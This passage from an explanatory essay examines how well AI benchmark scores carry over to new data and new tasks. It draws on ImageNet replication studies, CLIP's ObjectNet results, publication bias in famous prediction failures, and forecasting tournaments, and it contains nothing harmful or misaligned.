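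### New photographs, same ranking

ImageNet is the clearest case of a score that carried over well. By 2019 researchers had been tuning their systems to the same test photographs for years, and many suspected that the scores had become meaningless. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could.

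Every system did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. But the order of the systems hardly changed, and each one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Someone using the old scores to predict performance on the new photographs would have overestimated every system but been right about their ranking and the trend of improvement.

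The drop in accuracy depended on how the photographs were chosen. Recht and colleagues asked online workers whether each photograph matched its label. Average accuracy fell by about 12 points on a set whose labels workers confirmed about as often as the originals, but rose by 2 points on a set with the most often confirmed labels. The systems and categories were the same, so the rule for choosing photographs moved the average by about 14 points.

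Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues later found a flaw in the matching (*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, 2020). Each photograph's agreement rate came from only a few workers, so some photographs seemed clearer than they were, and the new set was harder than intended. Correcting for this reduced the unexplained fall from 11.7 points to about 3.6.

Image-recognition systems often, but not always, keep the same ranking when the images change. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy on changed images closely tracked accuracy on familiar ones in many datasets. One exception was detecting tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, where systems with similar scores on the original data could perform very differently. Teney and colleagues found datasets on which systems with higher scores on familiar images did worse on unfamiliar ones.

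The pattern can also break when a system has learned in a different way. OpenAI's CLIP, from 2021, learned from images and captions on the internet instead of ImageNet's labels. One version scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as an older network called ResNet-101. But on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles and in odd places, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%.

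All of these studies tested systems on the same task, labelling photographs, with new photographs. They are good evidence that rankings often stay similar on new items of a familiar kind. Li found the same when comparing systems on the easier and harder questions in MMLU. The photograph studies give much less support for using exam scores to predict how systems will do with frightened patients, where the correlation between scores was almost zero.

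### Counting the predictions that came true

Cases like Watson and radiology are famous because they went wrong, so they are a biased sample of predictions. Suppose people use benchmark scores to make 100 predictions about new tasks, and 20 fail. If journalists write about half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes, the published record will contain ten failures and four successes. A reader would conclude that 71% of predictions fail, when the true figure is 20%. AI companies have the opposite incentive and publicise the predictions that came true.

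Nobody seems to have systematically tallied predictions from benchmark scores to new kinds of task. The closest things are forecasting tournaments, which fix their questions in advance and count every answer. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups were too pessimistic, but they were predicting a test result, not whether success on one kind of task would carry over to another.

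A proper tally of these predictions would need a list drawn up before anyone knew the results. Researchers could, for example, take every claim about practical work in a year's model announcements and record the task, the expected success rate and a date. They would also have to define failure in advance, so that a hospital's decision not to buy a system isn't later counted as evidence that the system didn't work.

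A few researchers have begun to record their predictions. The members of CRUX, an evaluation project at Princeton, logged theirs before they tested AI agents on research, according to MINT Research. In early 2026, Anson Ho found that AI failed at every part of his job he tried to hand over. Hong and colleagues report that he expected this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.
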